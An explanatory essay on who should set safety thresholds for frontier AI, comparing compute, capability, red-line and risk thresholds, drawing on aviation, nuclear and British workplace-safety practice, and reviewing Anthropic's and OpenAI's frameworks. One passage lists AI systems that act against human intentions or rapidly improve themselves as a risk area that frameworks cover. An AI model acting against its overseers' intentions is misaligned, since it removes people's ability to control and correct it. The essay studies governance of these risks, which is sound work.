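# Who should set the safety thresholds for frontier AI: industry, government or the public

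## What a safety threshold is and which decisions it contains

A safety threshold is a limit, set in advance, beyond which an AI system must get further safeguards, stay unreleased or go offline. Thresholds apply mainly to frontier systems, meaning AI models or systems at or near the most capable level of their time. The companies that build those systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote most of the thresholds now in use. Before one of them releases a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, someone must decide how much danger is too much. Some people want companies to make that decision, while others favor governments, private regulators or panels of ordinary citizens.

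Similar cases already exist. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had banned working scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reports that there were five such cases and that the company could not assert that the scientists meant any harm. Knowledge used to make a weapon can also be used to make a vaccine, so a developer in this position has to decide how large a chance of misuse to accept for the sake of the vaccine.

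### Four kinds of threshold

In this field, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ideally, a threshold would limit risk directly, but risk is hard to measure, so most thresholds limit something correlated with it.

A compute threshold, the easiest kind to measure, is a number of arithmetic operations used in training a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. Developers can forecast the figure before training starts, which makes compute a convenient early filter, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms now produce high-risk systems with less compute, so a compute threshold can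 miss a small harmful model while giving evaluators many large harmless ones to test.

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do and, usually, the safeguards that the developer must then have in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the threshold is conditional: if a model exceeds it, stricter safeguards should follow. Testers can examine what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the deaths it might lead to. But the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

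A red line is a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed several, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the list and notes that "red line" has no universally accepted definition. A company cannot justify crossing a red line by arguing that its safeguards are good enough. Society therefore also gives up any benefits that good safeguards might have made safe to enjoy, and somebody still has to decide what "substantially" means.

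A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give this example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and could find no AI company with clear limits of the same kind. Risk thresholds can measure harms as different as a cyberattack and an epidemic in a single unit, such as expected deaths, which helps avoid putting too much effort into preventing one and too little into the other. But the risks are hard to estimate because frontier AI has little history of accidents, so estimators fall back on models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues therefore want companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and to rely on capability thresholds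 from day to day.

People use these terms inconsistently. OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds under the definitions above, and some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean only the ability, not the safeguards.

### Five decisions inside one phrase

Setting a safety threshold involves at least five decisions: which harms count, how much risk of them is tolerable, what to measure as a sign of that risk, whether a given model has crossed the threshold, and what must happen if it has. All five arise for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

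Someone first has to decide which harms to list. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. (The company was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (2026).) Biological and chemical capabilities met the criteria. Nuclear and radiological ones did not yet, so they went into a research category while OpenAI worked on threat models and tests. The "measurable" criterion is odd, since it can keep a grave harm off the main list merely for lack of a good test.

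After naming a harm, whoever sets the threshold must still decide its scope. Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit on harm arising within twelve months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The threshold also needs a baseline. Would-be attackers had textbooks and search engines before chatbots existed, so the usual practice is to count only the danger that a model adds. That increase looks large compared with a world without AI and small compared with a world in which rivals sell similar models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company includes the models it expects from its rivals in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. A legislature or an international body could make all these choices.

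The next decision is how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues imagine a company that, by releasing a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Whether 0.01% is too much depends on what the benefits are worth and who bears the loss if things go wrong, which knowledge of biology cannot settle. At the AI Action Summit, participants in talks convened by the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute treated this as the question of how safe is safe enough. The OECD's account of the talks, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, records their view that thresholds are full of value judgements, which a precise-looking probability can hide. Other industries have several methods for arriving at a figure. AI companies currently decide how much risk to accept through what they release, mostly without stating a number. A regulator or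 a citizens' panel could state one instead. Organisers choose a citizens' panel by lot to mirror a population, and its members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

Nobody can measure a probability of this sort directly by testing a model, so somebody must choose a sign that testers can observe. Koessler and colleagues describe a method that starts with a tolerable level of risk and traces the pathways that lead from a model's abilities to deaths. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so. A company that leaves out likelihood still accepts some level of risk, but doesn't know what that level is.

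The wording of a threshold determines which models and harms it covers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the threshold covered models that could substitute for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and it included any harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic (2026), which revised the threshold in May, says it did so because the new version better tracks the threat it has in mind. The revision appears to have made two separate changes. Lowering the severity to the level of COVID-19 widened the set of harms that count,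 while requiring a model to substitute for specialists, rather than just provide "significant help", made the threshold harder to cross. An outside body of scientists might have accepted one change and rejected the other.

Whoever chooses which sign of danger to measure must also account for Goodhart's law, which holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A developer that wants to stay under a compute limit can seek more capability through more efficient training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, raises capability without lowering perplexity (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity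 as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). Developers under a perplexity limit would therefore have good reason to focus on reasoning, and the limit would become a less and less reliable measure of danger.

Capability tests can have the same problem even when a company acts in good faith. A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, and a company with a release date has little reason to try harder. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Risk estimates are even more subjective, and Koessler and colleagues expect that companies could exploit this to get the figure they want and make it look plausible. One remedy they suggest is to split the estimate for a biological attack among separate assessors, with one judging how much a model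 helps with the idea, another with acquiring the agent, and others with its magnification, formulation and release.

Even when a threshold is well placed, someone has to judge whether a particular model has crossed it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that most of the case depended on trials with human experts, that these may have involved fewer than ten people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. This is thin evidence for such an important finding, though the finding could still be correct.

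OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with a model called Astra. Early tests showed such strong hacking ability that the company could not rule out that the model had reached its own "critical" level, so it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued testing, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on whether a company presumes a model is safe until tests show danger or dangerous until tests show it is safe. Both companies judged their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. A government laboratory or an accredited auditor could make that decision instead.

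The last decision is what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for a model at its "high" level, and also during development for one at "critical". For models that cross either of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, and security against theft of the model. A developer can weaken the required response without moving the threshold. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's February 2026 rewrite turned some of its earlier promises to act alone into recommendations for the whole industry. Safeguards can also be missing in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026)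 describes an eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' traffic. A statute could set the required response and penalise developers that fail to carry it out.

No single party has to make all of these decisions. A parliament could name biological weapons as a harm that counts, a citizens' panel could recommend the tolerable risk, and a standards body could decide which test result corresponds to that risk. A public laboratory could run the test and leave the company to choose the safeguards. Some proposals already divide the decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint under which CAISI, a civilian US government agency, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend mitigations, but would have no power to approve or block a release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (2026) collects the key passages. The government would help judge the danger, and the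 company would still decide whether to release the model. Anthropic's stated position goes further. It thinks the best arrangement would probably have third parties determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are adequate.

### The positions under debate

Under self-governance, companies write and apply their own rules, either individually or jointly. OpenAI has its own rules, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, an internal advisory group may examine the result, and a committee of the board of the company's foundation may oversee it. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI also urges the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles.

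Licensing is a legal requirement to have a public authority's permission to begin or continue an activity. A private regulator is a non-government body that a government authorises to set or check rules. Public input is any organised way for people outside companies and government to influence a decision, from an opinion survey to a binding vote.

Much of the dispute concerns legitimacy, which means that the people affected by a decision have reason to accept the decider's right to make it. A decider can have legitimacy without competence, or the reverse. An elected assembly might have the right to set a limit for biological risk but choose a bad one. A company might choose a wise limit, yet people could still question its right to put their lives at risk.

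The position at the centre of the debate is that industry should set the rules and take public input into account. Companies would write the thresholds, find out in some organised way what the public thinks, consider it, and make the final decision. "Take into account" is vague, since a company that publishes its reasons for rejecting the public's advice has clearly done so, but one that commissions a survey and does nothing with it might claim the same. The position excludes a binding vote, because the public would then be making the decision.

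Jointly set rules are easy to confuse with two similar arrangements, since all three may involve the same people in the same meetings. The differences matter when the parties disagree. Suppose a company would accept the 0.01% increase in biological risk and the public, when asked, wants a tenth of that. If industry sets the rules with public input, the company may hear the objection and keep its figure. If government sets the rules and consults industry, officials choose the figure, and the company must obey even if they ignored its advice. If the rules are set jointly, neither side can impose a figure alone. They must agree on one or divide the decision, as in an option that Schuett and colleagues put to experts, in which governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them.

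The same survey included an option that changes over time, with companies in sole charge now and governments later, and another in which panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people set the thresholds. Each position can apply to only some of the five decisions. For example, someone may want parliament to decide which harms count and how much risk is tolerable, but trust only the developer's engineers to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

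## How a tolerable level of risk is chosen

Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants have long had to decide how much risk the public should tolerate. They study the risks people already take, ask people what they would accept, compare the cost of safety with the harm it prevents, or borrow a limit from another industry. Each method requires someone to judge whose losses count and how heavily, so the experience of these industries is relevant to who should set the limits for frontier AI.

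### What people do and what they say

The method of revealed preferences infers acceptable risk from behaviour. Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that society uses trial, error and correction to find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident records should show where the balance lies. Starr compared deaths with economic benefits for activities such as driving and flying, and suggested that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk grows roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

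Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran Starr's analysis on the same data and did not find that people accept a constant 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, and the two curves crossed. The involuntary curve rested on only three usable points. One of these was very uncertain because Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while the industry's economic output suggested $100 at most. If the reanalysis is right, a regulator can't set a limit for AI-assisted epidemics, a risk most victims would never have chosen, by dividing the risk that mountaineers accept by 1,000.

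Otway and Cohen also doubted that past choices can guide future ones, because people made those past choices with poor information and technology keeps changing society. That doubt applies strongly to AI. Using a chatbot to draft emails hardly amounts to agreeing to a higher chance of an epidemic, and people who have never used a chatbot face the same risk.

The alternative is to ask people, a method known as expressed preferences. In "How Safe is Safe Enough?" (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, should be lower or could be higher, and by how many times. Two qualities explained much of how risky the items seemed: dread, which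 people feel towards risks that are catastrophic and likely to kill, and unfamiliarity, which covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the exercise with US residents recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had barely changed, but dread now mattered more. An engineered epidemic would probably score high on both qualities, so a limit based on what people say they want would probably be stricter than one based on expected deaths alone.

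It is hard to turn these answers into a limit, however. Participants who had just rated risks wanted cars to be about eight times safer, whereas those who had rated benefits wanted them about five times safer. With only 83 participants, the gap may be noise, but people's answers may also depend on what they have just been thinking about. Handguns were rated the riskiest item on the list, yet on average people asked for little or no reduction in the risk. This average may hide a split between people who wanted much tighter control and people who wanted less. Even when a survey reveals such a disagreement, somebody still has to decide how to settle it.

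### Costs, benefits and borrowed limits

Cost-benefit analysis expresses an activity's harms and benefits in a common unit, usually money. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* describes it as very likely the most widely used economic method for judging technologies in the United States, where nearly all regulatory agencies rely on it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained how it uses the method in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes, and used higher values for risks that people are especially averse to. At the basic figure, a safety measure that would prevent ten deaths is worth about £10 million.

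Regulators use this method more often to choose safety measures than to decide how much total risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues (2024) found few regulators that had systematically set an acceptable total. The main exception was shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance can be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

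Adding up costs and benefits also hides who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. A project can pass a cost-benefit test because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay them. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) proposes instead that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He contrasts a factory worker who chooses a cheap house by the gate with a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the factory arrived. A uniform limit treats the two alike. Fischhoff's principle would be very demanding if applied strictly to frontier AI, since an epidemic started with a model's help could kill people in countries where hardly anyone benefits from the model. He accepts that regulators would need to compromise to make the principle workable.

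Most regulators have taken a simpler route and copied limits from other industries or countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. For the risk to one individual, copying has produced some agreement, and many regulators use one death per million people a year. They agree much less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The first figure comes from British limits for transporting dangerous substances and the second from Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of the gap may exist because a limit for one tunnel should be lower than a limit for a whole country's traffic. Even so, a 100,000-fold difference suggests that engineering alone does not determine the limit.

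Attitudes to large accidents account for some of the variation. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times less likely. For 1,000 deaths, the limit is one in a billion a year. If the Dutch regulator cared only about expected deaths, a tenfold rise in deaths would lower the limit only tenfold, and the limit for 1,000 deaths would be one in ten million.

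### The numbers in use and who set them

British regulators combine several of these methods. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three regions. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in rare circumstances. This protects individuals even when society as a whole would gain from exposing them. Below a lower limit, a risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

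*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the American and French reactor limits below. HSE set the British limits, and the Dutch figure follows from the formula above.

| Activity | Limit | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; large radioactive release: 1 in a million per reactor-year | NRC |
| French nuclear reactor | Reactor failure: 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | French nuclear regulator |
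| Dutch nuclear accident killing 1,000 | 1 in a billion per year | Dutch nuclear regulator |
| British workers | Upper limit on the risk of death: 1 in 1,000 per year | HSE |
| British public | Upper limit: 1 in 10,000 per year; broadly acceptable: 1 in a million | HSE |
| Major British industrial site | Accident killing 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 per year | HSE |
| US airliner | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

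The limit that engineers apply to major industrial sites today comes from a political judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the risk to people living around the installations there, and after improvements ministers judged that risk just tolerable. HSE turned their judgement into a general numerical limit, but warned that it might not suit a very different danger, such as a burst dam.

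According to a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), industry bodies including the Atomic Industrial Forum and the Electric Power Research Institute made early proposals for nuclear safety goals, but the commission then made its own proposal and set the goals in a 1986 policy statement. Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to demonstrate that they meet it.

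Aviation's limit for each type of catastrophic failure is derived from a target for all accidents. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the general objective is less than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. The overall target is based on how much safety people want, while the figure of 100 is an engineering assumption.

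In practice these numbers are less rigid than they look. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and says that the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most do much better. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how industry uses the British targets. Public concern can also lead to strict controls even when the risk is low. After four young people died canoeing at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license providers of adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low and the government normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. A consultation had confirmed that the public wanted the new controls.

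### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want to bring this practice to AI, while accepting that no one can measure AI risk as precisely as engine failure. Their procedure starts with a risk threshold. Whoever sets it must first specify the kind of harm, the period, the territory and how directly the model has to cause the harm, and then choose a level. Choosing the level requires weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

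Next, analysts model how an AI's capabilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the limit. They can draw on near misses, small incidents and trends, and check how much the result changes when they alter an assumption. They also work out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. Developers then test each new model against the capability threshold, so nobody has to estimate deaths again for every release. American nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide which new requirements to impose on power plants.

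The risk threshold only informs these decisions. A company could keep a capability threshold that looks too lax if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capabilities brought large benefits. This is sensible when estimates are poor, but a company eager to release a model could use either reason as an excuse. Koessler and colleagues also suggest firmer arrangements, in which exceeding a risk threshold could oblige the company to run more tests or to notify a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

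One argument for risk thresholds is that companies should commit to a limit before they build a model, because once they have paid for it, they have strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. A threshold also ties risk estimates to consequences, and it leaves developers free to look for cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a detailed rule might require the wrong ones. However, a regulator must then check each company's reasoning and perhaps make its own estimates.

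Their main objection is that AI risks are hard to estimate, because there have been so few past accidents and nobody understands well how the systems work or why they fail. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points. Neither can estimate the risks well alone, whoever has the final say.

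Another objection is that AI developers, like producers of electricity, cannot foresee every use of their product or answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues partly agree, and would apply risk thresholds mainly to single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream business could be held responsible instead of the developer. People will also disagree about the value of a life or what is owed to future generations, which they see as a reason to start the discussion early.

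Koessler and colleagues say that regulators are the most legitimate actors to choose the tolerable level of risk, and that companies should do it only until regulators do. The harm from a frontier system would fall largely on outsiders, while the developer collects the revenue, so a company has reason to accept more risk than society would. This argument is stronger against companies than for regulators, because an agency may lack expertise or grow too close to the industry, and its legitimacy depends on whether it answers to people who can remove or overrule it. The proposal also leaves companies a large role, since a regulator could set the tolerable risk and let developers work out the capability thresholds.

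### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and only show how the arithmetic works. Suppose society decides to tolerate an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that AI will lead to an attack killing 1,000 people. On average this comes to one death every ten years, although in reality there would be no deaths in almost every year and 1,000 in a very bad one. Suppose also that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack. For small probabilities,

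added yearly chance ≈ attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt.

Dividing 1 in 10,000 by 20 gives 5 in a million, so AI may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most that amount. If five developers share this allowance equally, each may add 1 in a million. Analysts would then look for the level of ability at which a model, with its safeguards, would add that much risk, and set the capability threshold there.

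The hypothetical society is fairly tolerant of risk. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Under the Dutch nuclear formula, the total allowance would be 100,000 times smaller.

The analysts could be wrong by a factor of ten. If there are 200 attempts a year, or if the models help ten times as much as the analysts think, the added chance is 1 in 1,000 and the expected toll is one death a year. If both estimates are ten times too low, the added chance is 1 in 100. If the analysts instead overestimate the risk, a developer might hold back a model that adds only a tenth of the permitted risk, which would delay any medical research the model would have sped up.

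Errors of this size are likely, because no test can measure such small probabilities directly. Testers would need about three million independent attempts, all failures, to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 1 in a million. According to MCNAIR's review, Anthropic's key weapons trials may have involved fewer than ten people. To get a probability from such trials, analysts have to estimate each stage of an attack separately and combine the results, so an error at any stage carries into the final estimate.

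Even a developer with perfect estimates would not know its share of the tolerable risk. The figure of 1 in a million assumes that each group of attackers uses all five models and that the models' contributions add up. If each group uses only one model, every developer could go up to 5 in a million without society exceeding its limit. The right figure depends on how attackers use all five companies' models, and each company sees only its own users. It also depends on the number of developers. If a sixth enters, either the first five must give up part of their allowance or the newcomer gets none, and none of the six has the authority to decide which.

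The worst case arises when the models are substitutes. Suppose any one of the five would raise an attacker's chance of success by 50 in a million, and using a second would add nothing. Withdrawing one model would change nothing, since attackers could turn to the other four. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the five together raise the risk to ten times society's limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a similar problem can develop gradually. Developers measure added risk from different baselines, and if those baselines shift as models improve, the total risk can keep growing without anyone noticing.

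Aviation regulators mostly avoid having to divide a total level of risk among companies, because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole aircraft and can divide the allowed risk among its parts. For AI, someone would have to set the total and split it among rival companies. The companies could try to do this by agreement, but an agreement would not bind a developer that refused to sign.

### Are thresholds a technical matter?

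Only some of the questions in the example are technical. Experts usually answer those best, but people who argue for leaving thresholds to experts often treat all of the work as technical.

| Question | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|
| How many groups will attempt an attack each year? | Factual |
| How much does a model raise their chance of success? | Factual |
| How much do the safeguards reduce it? | Factual |
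| Is an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year tolerable? | Value |
| Are 1,000 deaths at once worse than 1,000 separate deaths? | Value |
| How should developers share the allowance? | Value, informed by what safeguards cost each of them |
| How large should the safety margin be? | Both |

Experts are the right people to ask about the factual questions, even though they can be badly wrong. But expertise in virology or machine learning gives nobody special authority over the value questions. Fischhoff also doubts that risk professionals can answer those on the public's behalf, because they meet the public too irregularly, live too differently from it, and disagree with one another about what it wants.

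Britain once divided the work of setting limits on workers' exposure to toxic substances between two bodies. As the Health and Safety Executive described the system in 2001, a working group called WATCH examined the scientific evidence and looked for a level of exposure with minimal risk to health. If it could not identify a safe level, a committee called ACTS weighed the danger to workers against the cost and effort of reducing it. Both bodies included representatives of employers and employees as well as scientists. The Health and Safety Commission then consulted the public before approving a limit.

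Values affected even the scientific stage. WATCH added safety factors when the data were weak or came from animals, and the size of a safety factor depends partly on how much one minds being wrong. The same would happen with AI. Two analysts with identical evidence can put a model on opposite sides of a threshold if one reports the most likely estimate and the other a cautious one. Whoever chooses the tolerable risk should therefore also tell the analysts how cautious to be.

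Experts can fairly reply that value judgements made in ignorance are also dangerous. People who choose a limit without knowing what benefits it would prevent may forbid a model that would have saved more lives than it endangered. This is a good reason for experts to advise at every stage. A legislature might even delegate the whole decision to an expert agency, as legislatures often do, but the agency's right to decide would then come from the legislature rather than from its expertise.

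The public cannot vote on every number either. Fischhoff points out that people need long and careful interviews to form a considered view of such trade-offs. He proposes finding out what kinds of trade-off most people would accept once they understood them, and using this to guide the analysis. A citizens' panel could also provide this guidance. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends cost-benefit analysis along with explicit steps to find out what concerns the public and why. In their survey of experts, Schuett and colleagues also asked about ways of choosing AI thresholds.

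### The danger of false precision

Some critics would object to setting a numerical limit at all. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, a limit of 1 in a million looks far more exact than it is. A company could report a risk of 0.9 in a million and declare its model safe when nobody knows the real figure. The data are much better in HSE's field, yet HSE also warns that numerical estimates can mislead when used alone, and says decision-makers should combine them with other engineering evidence.

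Aviation regulators sometimes set safety requirements without using probabilities. The guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from the usual failure analysis, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely one is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. AI regulators could do the same, for example by requiring strong security for any model with certain abilities, whatever the estimated risk.

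This objection is strong against letting a single estimate decide a release, but weaker against setting a limit, because a limit can be exact even when the estimates are not. Parliament can decide that 1 in 10,000 is the most risk it will tolerate, just as it could set a speed limit before speedometers were accurate. The uncertainty then affects how a company should show compliance. If estimates may be ten times too low, a regulator could require the best estimate to be no more than a tenth of the limit. In the invented example, this would lower each developer's allowance from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. A company that wanted a larger allowance would have a reason to improve its evidence, but also a temptation to understate its uncertainty.

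Some participants at the AI Action Summit argued that frontier AI is too new and too general for limits like those in aviation. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it, according to the OECD's account of the talks. The reply has some merit, but unlike a reactor, a frontier model has no single main purpose or fixed location.

Companies appear to have made little progress towards numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, without stating the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one provider a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. That provider's framework refers to "severe harm" without defining it and promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level.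 The evaluators accept that the science is immature, but they want the company to state the tolerance it uses now, since it will operate with one anyway. They recommend a maximum for each type of risk, ideally expressed as a probability and a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

Others are working on limits that don't depend on probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes intolerable-risk thresholds and red lines as an emerging area that draws on arms control, international humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. HSE likewise believes society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. Such limits avoid false precision about how likely a disaster is. But almost any capable model adds some tiny chance of disaster, so a regulator enforcing one would still have to decide which chances are too small to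 count.

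## Who writes the thresholds in use today

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each company promised to publish its own safety framework, setting thresholds and setting out what happens when a model reaches them. The thresholds were to mark the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. If nothing could bring the risk below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

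This is a strong promise, but the companies that made it also define its terms. They agreed to set thresholds "with input from trusted actors" (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*). The commitments mention home governments as a possible source, but give nobody outside the company a veto. A developer that consulted a government laboratory and then ignored its advice would have kept the promise. It is less clear whether redefining "intolerable" after building a model that had crossed the old threshold would break it.

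### From a threat to a threshold

More than a dozen developers have published frameworks since signing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes how the Forum's members, who include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as well as the three companies with the best-known frameworks, set their thresholds. Staff and outside specialists often start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and work out which steps an attacker might need a model's help with. They may also start from a model's abilities and ask how someone could misuse them. They use forecasts, workshops and tabletop exercises to list abilities that could enable extreme harm. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example.

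Members agree fairly well on which harms a framework should cover. Each member's framework covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

A company can still sell a model that reaches a capability threshold if it judges the model's safeguards good enough. According to the Forum, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. A nuclear regulator would specify a probability, but these frameworks let the company decide what "sufficiently", "appropriately" or "effectively" means for each model.

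The Forum says that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding how much risk to accept for which benefits ultimately requires inclusive public discussion and suitable institutions. Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework includes such a step.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy, revised by the company in July 2026, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. It will do the same if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. For example, if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubling in speed would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic worries that AI that speeds up AI research could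 bring every other danger sooner.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, propose any change to the policy. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which therefore has no veto over the wording. However, the trustees elect a majority of the board, so directors who ignored the trust might lose their seats. The scaling officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and interprets the policy.

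The two executives have the final say on risk assessments, with one exception. In a risk report, Anthropic explains why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that argument depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trust more power over that argument than over the thresholds.

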